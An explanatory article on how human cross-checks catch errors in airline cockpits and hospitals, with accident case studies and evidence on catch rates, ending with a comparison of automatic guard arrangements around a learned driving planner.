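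At Chambéry, France, the captain of a Boeing 737 forgot to enter the takeoff weight, and the software used the weight from the previous flight. The British Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Boeing 737-33A, G-ZAPZ* (2013) reports that the crew did not cross-check the data and took off with the wrong speeds and thrust. The aircraft's rear fuselage was damaged.

Airbus recommends that each pilot do a separate calculation, according to the AAIB (2017), but easyJet preferred to use a single tablet, FlightGlobal reported. The pilot monitoring did the calculation, the pilot flying checked each crucial item, and they started again after any distraction. They then compared the tablet's "green dot" speed, which gives the best ratio of lift to drag, with the flight computer's figure. Because this speed depends mainly on weight, the comparison can expose a wrong weight but not a wrong runway.

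Two pilots can make the same error even when they calculate separately. In September 2021 an Embraer crew in Berlin planned to start their takeoff from intersection L5. Each pilot did the calculation, and the results matched. The Dutch Safety Board's *Takeoff with erroneous takeoff data, Embraer 195-E2* (2023) explains that both had tapped K5, the line just above L5 in the app's menu. They had 1,320 metres less runway than they thought. The aircraft left the ground 443 metres before the end of the runway, and it could not have stopped in time if the crew had aborted near the decision speed.

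The menu was a shared cause of the two pilots' errors. Comparing two results cannot expose an error that both pilots have made, so they should also compare each entry with the load sheet and the chart. The AAIB's *Airbus A319-111, G-EZBI* (2020), a report on a similar incident in Nice, suggests that an improved automatic check on takeoff data could act as another barrier. EASA's *NPA 2025-01 (A)* (2025) proposes design rules for large aeroplanes to deal with such errors.

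**Checklists.** Pilots first set up the cockpit from memory in a fixed order, which they call a *flow*. They then use a checklist to confirm the most critical items. Before landing, one pilot reads out "landing gear", and the other looks at the indicator and answers "down, three green", meaning that three lights show the wheels locked in place. If an interruption leaves the crew unsure where they stopped, the FAA tells them to restart that part of the list. At the end, one pilot announces that the checklist is complete.

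Some crews skip the flow and use the checklist as a to-do list. They then go through the cockpit once instead of twice and miss any item that appears only in the flow.

A pilot repeats each clearance to the controller, who listens for mistakes. One pilot then dials the new altitude and points at the display while the other confirms the number aloud. At some airlines the second pilot points too, which makes it harder to agree without looking. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) describes a similar routine at US Airways for entries into the automatic flight systems. Pilots confirm the entry with each other, activate it, monitor what the aircraft does and intervene if necessary.

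**Callouts.** If the aircraft is above its proper descent path, the pilot monitoring might call "one dot high", a reading from the instrument display. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and corrects the descent. Silence may mean the pilot flying is overloaded or has lost consciousness. The FAA suggests that airlines let the pilot monitoring take control after two unanswered calls, by saying "I have control", for example. Dismukes and Berman favour callouts that give the size of the problem, such as "20 knots fast", because an overloaded pilot can act on them immediately.

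Airlines need to agree in advance on the words pilots use to call out a problem. During a takeoff in Berlin, the first officer felt that the aircraft was accelerating slowly and considered calling for full thrust. He kept quiet because he thought an unfamiliar call might make the captain abort the takeoff.

**Approach gates.** An approach is *stable* when the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, with the flaps, landing gear and engine thrust set for landing. Airlines set a height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, by which the approach must be stable. If it isn't, the crew must *go around*, which means climb away and try again. One airline that Berman observed checked the approach at three heights, or gates. Crews could still correct problems found at 1,500 and 1,000 feet, but they had to go around if the approach was unstable at 500 feet.

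A fixed gate spares crews a decision they are badly placed to make. A crew struggling to slow down may have no attention left to judge whether they will succeed, and earlier successes on long runways can make them overconfident on a short one. However, a fixed gate also catches harmless cases, such as an aircraft that meets every requirement except that its engines need a few more seconds to reach the right thrust. Pilots may reasonably stay silent in such cases, but the habit can spread to dangerous approaches. Dismukes and Berman question whether 1,000 feet is always realistic, and consider the worst outcome to be a limit that crews routinely break. An airline would do better to set a lower gate and enforce it.

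### A wrong altitude, check by check

Suppose an aircraft is passing 31,000 feet, descending at 2,000 feet a minute, when the controller clears it to 24,000. The pilot monitoring reads this back correctly, but the pilot flying dials 14,000. The crew and the controller have several chances to catch the mistake:

1. At 31,000 feet, the pilot flying points at the display and says "fourteen thousand". The pilot monitoring remembers 24,000 and objects. The correction takes two seconds.
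2. If the pilot monitoring was distracted, the next check comes three minutes later. At 25,000 feet the pilot monitoring should call "1,000 feet to go". The pilot flying looks at the display, sees 14,000 and realises that something is wrong.
3. During the last 1,000 feet, both pilots should watch the aircraft level off. When the autopilot does not start to level, either pilot can point this out, and the pilot flying can stop the descent.
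4. If the aircraft goes below 24,000 feet, the controller can see this on radar and call the crew. In parts of Europe, aircraft also transmit the altitude that the pilots have selected, so the controller may notice the 14,000 much earlier.
5. If another aircraft is level at 23,000 feet directly below, TCAS can command a climb. With a threshold of 35 seconds, it could do so at about the time the descending aircraft reaches 24,000 feet.

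The second check works only if the pilot monitoring makes the call from the clearance and the altimeter. The aircraft's chime sounds 1,000 feet before the *selected* altitude, in this case at 15,000 feet. Dismukes and Berman often saw pilots wait for the chime before making the call. A pilot who does that here will call 10,000 feet too late, because the callout will depend on the same wrong number as the autopilot and the chime.

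If both pilots mishear the clearance as 14,000, their checks on each other won't catch the mistake, because they will agree at every step. The controller has to catch it in the readback or on radar, and if the controller misses it, only TCAS is left.

Berman saw one of these checks fail on a real flight. A crew passing 31,000 feet received a clearance to 24,000, and the first officer set and announced the new altitude. The captain was distracted by a conversation and did not verify it.

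### How crews came to check each other

In October 1935, the prototype of Boeing's B-17 bomber crashed on take-off in Ohio, killing two of the crew. The crew had not released a lock that held the control surfaces still while the aircraft was parked. The Army's pilots responded by writing short checklists for the steps that anyone might forget, because the pilots on board had been highly experienced and better training was not an obvious remedy.

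A checklist does not help if nobody is watching the aircraft. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were approaching Miami when the light for the nose wheel failed to come on. They levelled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot and became absorbed in the faulty bulb. Someone probably nudged the control column, which released the autopilot's hold on altitude, and the aircraft slowly descended. Nobody reacted when a chime sounded. The controller saw a low altitude on his radar and asked how things were coming along, but did not mention the altitude. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 people.

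At Tenerife on 27 March 1977, two KLM crew members had doubts about their captain's take-off but could not stop him. Their Boeing 747 was waiting in fog while a Pan Am 747 taxied along the same runway. When the captain first began to take off, his copilot pointed out that they had no clearance. The copilot then read back a clearance for the route after take-off and added an ambiguous phrase about being "at take-off". The controller replied "OK" and told them to stand by, but another radio call partly blocked his message. The captain was already accelerating. The flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway, the captain answered emphatically that it was, and neither colleague objected again. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

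Controllers and pilots now use the word "take-off" only when giving, cancelling or reading back a takeoff clearance. The accident also influenced *crew resource management*, training in how to share work, use information from everyone on board and challenge a colleague. United Airlines started the first comprehensive programme in 1981. Junior pilots learned that speaking up was part of their job, and captains learned to invite it. Some captains now tell a new colleague before departure that they expect to make errors and want to hear about them. If a hint does not work, the junior pilot can challenge the captain directly and finally give an emergency warning.

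For years airlines called the second pilot the "pilot not flying". US Airways changed this to "pilot monitoring", and the FAA adopted the term in 2003. The FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4* (2016) repeats the reason for the change, that a title should describe what pilots do instead of what they don't do. Sumwalt and colleagues found that airlines had treated monitoring as secondary to tasks such as operating the radio. A first officer who delayed typing to watch a complicated taxi route could expect criticism.

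### Three takeoffs without flaps

Before takeoff, pilots extend the flaps, panels on the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. The crew use a checklist to confirm the flap setting, and a separate warning sounds if they apply takeoff thrust with the flaps in the wrong position. An accident should therefore require both the checklist and the warning to fail on the same takeoff, which has happened at least three times.

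In August 1987, the crew of Northwest flight 255, an MD-82, skipped the taxi checklist in Detroit. The takeoff warning had no electrical power, and investigators never established why. The crash killed 156 people. A year later, on Delta flight 1141, a Boeing 727 in Dallas, the flight engineer read out the flaps item and the first officer gave the correct answer, although the flaps were up. The takeoff warning also failed, and 14 people died.

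On 20 August 2008, the crew of Spanair flight 5022 returned to their stand in Madrid because a temperature probe on their MD-82 was overheating. Mechanics disabled the probe's heater. As the crew prepared to leave again, the captain interrupted a checklist just before the flaps item and told the copilot to request permission to taxi. In the final checklist, the copilot recited the expected flap setting, but the flaps were still up. The takeoff configuration warning did not sound, and the aircraft crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

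Spanish investigators could not prove why the warning failed. They suspected a relay that served both the warning and the probe heater. If they were right, one faulty part disabled the warning and caused the delay that disrupted the crew's routine. After the Detroit accident, the manufacturer had recommended testing the warning before every flight. Spanair's procedures did not require this, so a failure could go unnoticed until a crew needed the warning.

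The pilots' mistakes were not unusual. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) count 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) argue that such lapses come from the way normal memory handles familiar routines, not from a lack of expertise. Each step usually prompts the next, so an interruption can remove the prompt. A pilot who has set the flaps on hundreds of flights can also mistake a memory of an earlier flight for a memory of the current one. More experience does not remove that risk and may create more misleading memories.

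Newer aircraft give crews a better way to check their take-off settings. On an Airbus, the pilots press a button before take-off to test whether the flaps, tailplane and speed brakes are in the right positions, as Airbus' *How to make takeoff safer* (2024) explains. The crew can then find a mistake while they are still taxiing.

### Designing a check that pilots will carry out

"Monitor the altitude" is a poor instruction because a pilot can neglect it for ten minutes without noticing. A check should be scheduled and have a clear trigger. The FAA warns against checklists that crews may start at any time during taxi, and suggests a fixed point instead, such as 2,000 feet before the line where aircraft stop short of the runway. Many pilots turn on the taxi light when they receive permission to land, as a reminder that they have it. Berman saw only one pilot who always looked at the switch at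 the same point, 500 feet above the ground, while for the others the reminder worked only if they happened to notice it.

The trigger should also come at a quiet moment. A checklist during taxi takes a pilot's eyes off the runways and other aircraft. US Airways used to require a passenger announcement at 10,000 feet, when pilots are often changing radio frequencies and receiving new altitudes. The airline replaced it with two chimes and moved the arrival announcement to just after the aircraft leaves its cruising altitude. It also asked pilots to discuss the approach before starting down, because its observers had found that crews who waited until after the descent began made about 1.6 times as many errors during the descent and landing. Some of those crews may already have been rushed, so the late discussion may not have caused all the extra errors.

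Finally, the check should make the pilot look. The FAA advises against answers such as "set" or "checked", which a pilot can give from memory, and prefers that pilots state the actual position or value. But pilots can also recite a value from memory if it never changes, as the Dallas and Madrid crews did with the usual flap setting. Pointing at or touching the control helps, as does a slower pace. Dismukes and Berman note that a glance under 0.3 seconds is too short to take in what an instrument shows.

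Each answer should also cover only one thing. At one airline, "pressurization checked" stood for four switches and two indicators. Splitting the item makes each part harder to skip but lengthens the list, and longer lists are interrupted more often. In an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, a NASA researcher calls any checklist with two or more items "a trap". Electronic checklists ease the problem by sensing some switches and leaving pilots only the items that still need attention. But pilots may be tempted to do the original flow less carefully because they expect the computer to catch what they miss, which it can do only for switches with sensors.

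## Measuring how well human cross-checks catch errors

Engineers can test a flight computer's monitor by feeding it faults and counting how many it detects. Researchers cannot plant errors on passenger flights to test pilots in the same way, so they have observed ordinary flights, searched accident records, and run experiments on the ground, often with people who are not airline pilots.

### Sixty ordinary flights

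On the 60 airline flights that Berman observed, Dismukes and Berman counted 899 deviations from procedure, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. In 314 cases the crew made a mistake in operating the aircraft, such as setting a system incorrectly. The other 585 were lapses in the checks meant to catch such mistakes, 194 in using checklists and 391 in monitoring.

Only 18% of the deviations were caught and corrected. The other pilot made nearly two-thirds of the catches, so one pilot's checking of the other corrected about 11% of all deviations. Pilots who noticed their own mistakes accounted for some of the rest, and air traffic controllers and others for the remainder. The catch rate varied enormously with the type of deviation:

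| Deviation | Seen | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft system set incorrectly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Checklist used as a to-do list | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| Omitted verification | 113 | 1 | 1% |

Like latent failures in aircraft equipment, missed checks can go unnoticed until another mistake needs catching, because they leave nothing to see. By contrast, a wrong number on a panel stays in view until someone notices it, and controllers often correct a misheard instruction.

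As pilot monitoring, captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations made by the first officer who was flying, while first officers pointed out only 12.1% of those made by a flying captain. Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often. In simulator studies that he and Dismukes cite, first officers tended to hint while captains gave commands, and first officers were less likely to speak up if the captain would lose face. But the most common reason both captains and first officers gave for staying silent was that the error seemed too minor to mention.

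One observer made all these counts. He sometimes looked down to take notes, and he had to judge where pilots were looking from the angle of their heads. The crews also knew he was there, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Why other studies found higher catch rates

Klinect and colleagues (1999) reported that crews caught 36% of errors on 314 airline flights, and Thomas and Petrilli (2006) reported 63% in a flight simulator. Dismukes and Berman suggest that simulators do not fully reproduce the pressures of a real flight or its opportunities for error. They also think the observers on the 314 flights probably ignored very minor deviations of the kind Berman recorded.

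The totals support that explanation. Klinect's observers recorded 1.84 errors per flight, of which crews caught about 0.7. Berman recorded 15, of which crews caught about 2.7, so he saw about four times as many catches per flight even though his percentage was half as high. If lapses in checking are left out, Berman's crews caught 35% of their mistakes in operating the aircraft, almost the same as Klinect's figure. The match may be partly coincidence, because the two teams sorted errors differently.

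These percentages don't measure how likely a second pilot is to miss a dangerous error. Pilots in the simulator studies challenged high-risk errors more often than low-risk ones, so they probably miss dangerous errors less often than the average error. Nobody has measured how often pilots miss dangerous errors on real flights, because such errors are too rare to study there.

Dismukes and Berman call the 18% disquieting but judge that the overlapping safeguards as a whole work fairly well. They traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. In 89% of cases they found no effect beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. Another 2% led to further errors, and 9% put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed or an unstable approach. Deviations of this last kind occurred about 1.4 times per flight, and every flight landed safely.

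This is good evidence that the system works, but weak evidence that the cross-checks do. When a pilot forgets to call "1,000 feet to go" and the autopilot still levels off at the right altitude, the flight is safe because someone set the autopilot correctly. The missing callout would have mattered only if the setting had been wrong.

The 11 unstable approaches that Berman saw were a harder test. Two crews stabilised the aircraft before the airline's final gate, and one went around. The other eight broke the rules by continuing to land. All eight became stable before touchdown, though one was only 200 feet above the ground when it did and then landed too far along the runway.

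### What accident records can show

Cross-checks look much less effective in accident data. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 Through 1990* (1994) covers 37 crashes and other serious events. Investigators identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's mistake. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

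The 84% figure comes only from accidents, so it leaves out the flights on which monitoring worked and can't show how often monitoring fails. Suppose crews make 10,000 dangerous errors and the pilot monitoring catches 99% of them. If the remaining 100 all end in accidents, investigators will find that monitoring failed in every accident, even though it caught 9,900 errors.

The NTSB's selection was even narrower. American airlines had 293 accidents in the period, but the study included only those that had a major investigation and in which the NTSB cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. It acknowledged that it could not compare these crews with crews on successful flights.

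Comparisons within the sample are more useful, because they show which mistakes are hardest to challenge. Poor tactical decisions made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. Many were failures to act, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. These are much harder for a first officer to challenge than a switch in the wrong position, because there is no clear moment when a captain's delay becomes a mistake. The first officer may keep waiting, hoping the captain is about to act. This is a strong argument for fixed approach gates, which define when the first officer should speak.

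Cross-checks may also be weaker when the two pilots are new to flying together. Of the 15 accidents with records on this point, 11 happened on the pilots' first day flying together. In Berman's sample of 56 ordinary flights, 18 had pilots on their first day together, and those crews made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for the others. The comparison between the accidents and the ordinary flights is rough because they come from different airlines and decades.

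### Two people watching one machine

Cross-checks can also fail because both people trust the same automation. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, people miss an event because the aid did not alert them to it. In a *commission error*, they follow the aid's advice even though other instruments contradict it.

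*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events needing a response, and the experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect but the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still raised the number of correct responses overall, from about 84 to 89 out of 100, because it helped students respond to the events it detected. But it made them worse at catching the events it missed, which is a problem when people are supposed to back it up.

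A second experiment tested whether another person would help catch errors. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

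If two people each miss 31% of unannounced events and their misses are independent, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each kind, a gain that large would very probably have shown up. It seems that either the partners tended to miss the same events or the co-pilots watched much less than the pilots. Both explanations are plausible because the two students shared one aid and one of them had arithmetic to do.

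The experimenters also found that telling students they must verify the aid's advice made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "verify" beside it. Students who were taught about automation bias and how it causes errors made fewer commission errors, averaging 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary instruction, but just as many omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their published paper. This difference makes sense because trained students can question false advice, but have no cue to look for a problem when the aid is silent.

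The results only partly apply to airline crews. The students had a few minutes of practice, risked nothing and had no set times for checking. Their aid missed 6% of events, which would be intolerable in a cockpit. In a parallel simulator study, professional pilots in two-person crews showed the same bias, but the study did not compare them with pilots flying alone, so nobody knows how much the second pilot helped. The experiments do show that adding a second person does not automatically add an independent check. Professionals seem to face the same problem, since Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed the "1,000 feet to go" call about a third of the time, often because they waited for the chime.

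### Double-checking drugs in hospital

Hospitals offer a more direct comparison, because one nurse or two can do the same job. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them. In an Australian trial that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, wards used one nurse for some periods and two for others. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, about 29% lower. A second check that independently caught nine errors out of ten would have cut the rate to about 0.3.

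Researchers can also plant errors in a simulation, which they cannot do with real patients. Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses a simulated patient. A single check caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight in 9% of cases, and a double check caught it in 33%. For a vial of the wrong drug, a single check caught the error in 54% of cases and a double check in 100%. With so few pairs, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the difference for the dose could be due to chance. The second nurse seems to have helped more when the error was visible on a label than when finding it took a calculation.

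Everyday practice looks less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving 5,140 doses of medication in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 of these independently. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer to a calculation, before asking for agreement. Among doses that required a double check, double-checking had no clear association with fewer errors.

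That result is weaker than it sounds because nurses skipped or left incomplete only 231 of the required checks, a small group for comparison. Far too few checks were independent to judge how well independent checks work. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have checked more carefully because they had a reason to, or the nurses who volunteered for an extra check may have been more careful anyway. A hospital that wants independent checks has to arrange them, for instance by having the second nurse calculate the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer.

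### One pilot in the cruise

If cross-checks catch so few deviations, an airline might question whether both pilots need to be awake for the whole flight. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined this idea for EASA in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Their project included simulator trials in which a pilot was alone for up to 150 minutes.

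The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the absence of the second. The autopilot would stay on, equipment would monitor the lone pilot's condition, and the pilot would wake the other if anything became too difficult. Airlines could then fly some long routes with fewer pilots. European rules already set a precedent by allowing one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes during a flight.

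Some simulator results support letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal operation. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. They gave several reasons:

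- **Incapacity.** In an older simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a pilot's subtle incapacitation. No available equipment could match a colleague's ability to recognise strange behaviour or ask a question. Cabin crew could look in, but only at intervals, and cargo flights may have none.
- **Fatigue.** In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.
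- **Waking up.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet may leave only 15 seconds to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask.
- **Cross-checking.** No system could replace the second pilot's check on every task and decision. In a simulated medical emergency, one lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned.
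- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, which is less than the 150-minute period in the trials.

The researchers concluded that evidence was missing, which does not show that solo cruising would cause more accidents. The manufacturers had not given them enough detail to assess some of the proposed systems. But EASA required equal safety, so the manufacturers have to supply the missing evidence.

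A low catch rate does not make the second pilot dispensable. Berman's 18% catch rate covers hundreds of trivial lapses, while crews and controllers caught most of the wrong autopilot settings. The second pilot can also take over if the other collapses, a benefit that counts of procedural deviations don't measure. Skitka's experiments give the manufacturers some support on one narrow point, that a second person may add little when both are waiting for the same alarm, but they did not test judgement or incapacity.

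EASA accepted the conclusion and turned to a "smart cockpit" that would monitor alertness and reduce workload. Manufacturers will have to prove its benefits in normal two-pilot flying before regulators consider removing a pilot. *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert, June 2025) reported that the agency would need more research and new technology before going further. EASA has continued to prepare for more automation, and by September 2026 it was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different parts of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

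On 29 September 2026, the US FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two, as Htin (2026) reported in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*. The arrangement had lasted 40 years and covered roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), a German news report, attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions. Business jets differ from airliners in their pilots and operations, so the case is weak evidence about accident rates in a solo cruise, but it is a reason for caution about relying on conditions that operators can ignore.

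### Air France flight 447

In 2009, the automatic monitors on Air France flight 447 worked correctly when ice blocked the A330's airspeed probes, but the crew then lost control of a flyable aircraft, which stalled over the Atlantic. The computers found that the speed readings no longer agreed, so they rejected them and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust. The captain had left for a rest break about eight minutes earlier, so two surprised co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and near storms.

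According to the French investigators, the BEA, the pilot flying then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and lost speed. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told him several times to go back down. The cross-check had caught the error, but the correction was too small and did not last. The two sidesticks on an Airbus are not mechanically linked, so the pilot monitoring could not feel how far back his colleague was pulling.

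The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, with the aircraft already stalled and falling. By then valid speed readings had come back, but none of the three pilots identified the stall. The warning made the stall harder to recognise because it went silent when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set it off. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

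Crews in earlier incidents with blocked probes had kept control, so one disaster does not show that pilots usually fail at such handovers. It does show that people must also respond correctly after a fault is detected, a difficulty shared by those who supervise automated cars. Keeping roughly the same pitch and thrust would have held the aircraft near a safe speed while the readings recovered, which took about a minute, but the crew first had to work out what had happened. The BEA recommended regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and simulator training that surprises crews.

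## Choosing which guards to put around a learned driving planner

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct the planner's dangerous mistakes, so the checks on the planner have to be automatic. Developers have to decide how many guards to add, what each can override and where each gets its information. In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. They ask whether engineers could *assure* each one, that is, justify a claim that it fails no more often than a stated rate.

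Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a wet, unlit street. A woman in dark clothes is crossing 45 metres ahead, just over three seconds away at that speed, and the main perception software fails to detect her. The world model shows an empty lane, so the planner proposes to keep the same speed.

The table compares this case with a simpler one, in which the world model includes the woman but the planner steers towards her anyway:

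| Arrangement | Planner steers at a pedestrian in the model | Main perception misses the pedestrian | Bloomfield and Rushby's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | Collision | Collision | Unassured |
| Action guard that shares the planner's world model | Guard blocks the path | Guard approves the collision | Unassured |
| Action guard with its own perception | Guard blocks the path | Guard blocks the path if its own perception finds her | Unassured |
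| Two perception systems feeding one model, plus an action guard | Guard blocks the path | Guard blocks the path if she reaches the combined model | Weakly assured |
| Conventional emergency backup only | Backup brakes late | Backup brakes late | Assured, within narrow limits |
| Action guard sharing the model, plus backup | Guard blocks the path | Backup brakes late | Assured by the backup |
| Two perception systems, action guard and backup | Guard blocks the path | Guard has a chance to act before the backup | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |

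The eighth arrangement adds several specialised backups to the last row.

### A guard that shares the planner's world model

An *action guard* checks each proposed path against the world model, using formulas for braking distances and safe gaps. Engineers can write it as conventional software and verify it thoroughly. In the example, the woman is missing from the model, and the nearest object in it might be a parked van 120 metres away. The guard would then correctly calculate that the car can stop before the van, and approve the path that hits her.

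Such a guard can still prevent many accidents. In simulations for *SafetyNet* (2021), a fallback layer around a learned planner cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%. It intervened when the planner's path left the drivable surface, touched an obstacle or another road user's predicted position, or needed impossibly sharp steering. These checks rely on objects that perception has already found, so the 95% is evidence that the layer catches planning mistakes, but not that it would protect pedestrians whom perception missed.

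An action guard cannot catch dangerous paths that come from perception errors, so the share of such paths limits what it can achieve. Suppose the planner proposes a fatal path once every 100 hours, and one in ten of those paths is caused by a person missing from the world model. Even a perfect action guard would let through one fatal path every 1,000 hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published proposals, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye for keeping safe distances, and REDriver, which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law.

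### A guard with its own perception

A second perception system gives the guard a chance to detect the woman. It can be simpler than the main one because it doesn't need to identify objects or work out where a pedestrian is looking. It can draw a generous safety box around everything it detects. If it detects her at 45 metres, the car can stop by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary.

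The collision still happens if both systems miss her, and darkness or rain can make both miss her even when they use different sensors. In simulations reported in *The Safety Shell* (2023), collisions increased in all three two-channel designs when both channels' world models were faulty.

Bloomfield and Rushby rate this arrangement no higher than the shared-model guard. That seems harsh, but they are rating what engineers can demonstrate, and nobody can feasibly demonstrate that two perception systems are almost completely independent. The car may still be much safer. If the second system finds 99 of every 100 people that the main one misses, fatal paths caused by missing a person fall from one every 1,000 hours to one every 100,000.

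Two world models will also sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, which causes false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to combine the two perception systems into one model, but if that model accepts only objects detected by both systems, it will discard the woman. Poor combination of sensor data contributed to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the car's world model to predict what the sensors should detect next. A large mismatch, such as laser reflections from a patch of road that should be empty, would trigger a slower and more careful analysis. If a vehicle that the car has been tracking disappears, the analysis might conclude that a white truck, invisible against the clouds, is blocking the view, and add the truck to the model. They claim only modest confidence in this design.

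### A simple emergency backup

The emergency backup resembles the automatic braking in ordinary cars. It uses conventional software, often with radar, to detect an obstruction ahead and brake hard. This task is simple enough that engineers can assure the backup's safety.

Because the backup is simple, it responds late. Suppose it recognises the woman as an obstruction at 20 metres, takes 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes and slows the car at 6 metres per second squared, a plausible rate on a wet road. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would stop about a metre short of her, but one travelling at 70 would hit her at almost 50.

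The backup also covers few of the ways cars crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American classification with 37 categories of accident, and tests in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. But a guard acting at the last second can only brake or swerve, so it doesn't need information about how the danger arose. A small set of backups might therefore cover many kinds of accident, if engineers could show that the car would always select the right response.

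The eighth arrangement develops this idea by dividing the operating domain into smaller ones, each with its own backup. In dense traffic, the car might use forward radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and slow down earlier. A separate detector would select the backup, so engineers would have to assure the detector too.

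Other guards reduce how often the backup has to act, as the limitation system does in a nuclear plant, so the backup can be less reliable. If a perfect shared-model guard lets through one fatal path every 1,000 hours, the backup can fail at most 3 times in 100,000 if the car is to meet the road target of 3 deaths per 100 million hours. With a second perception system that finds 99 in 100 of the people the first one misses, the backup can fail 3 times in 1,000. This assumes that the remaining cases are no harder for the backup than the others, which is doubtful when they are mostly people in dark clothes on wet roads.

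An intermediate guard can also make the response smoother. For example, the main system might identify an object as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. An intermediate guard that noticed the obstruction earlier could change lanes instead.

### Guarding the planner or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guarding a learned planner to trusting it, partly because guarding is easier. A guard only has to check that the proposed path is safe in the car's current situation, whereas a developer who trusted the planner would have to show that it chooses a safe path in every situation in its operating domain. Engineers have long used guards in the same way for bought-in software of uncertain quality.

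Bloomfield and Rushby welcome efforts to make the network itself trustworthy but do not think these efforts provide enough evidence. Some methods can guarantee that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer, but so far they work only on fairly simple systems, not on a car's object detector. Even with such a guarantee, a detector could consistently miss the woman.

The first argument against crude guards is that they raise false alarms. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly detects a danger, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. If only one in a million of those stops killed someone, the death rate from unnecessary braking alone would exceed the road target.

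A crude guard may also have less information than the planner it overrules. The planner may correctly classify a manoeuvre as safe but have to choose a worse one because the safe one would trigger the emergency brakes. In *The Safety Shell*'s simulations, a guard based on RSS braked at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. It also failed to keep the car moving in the tests where an object stayed in front.

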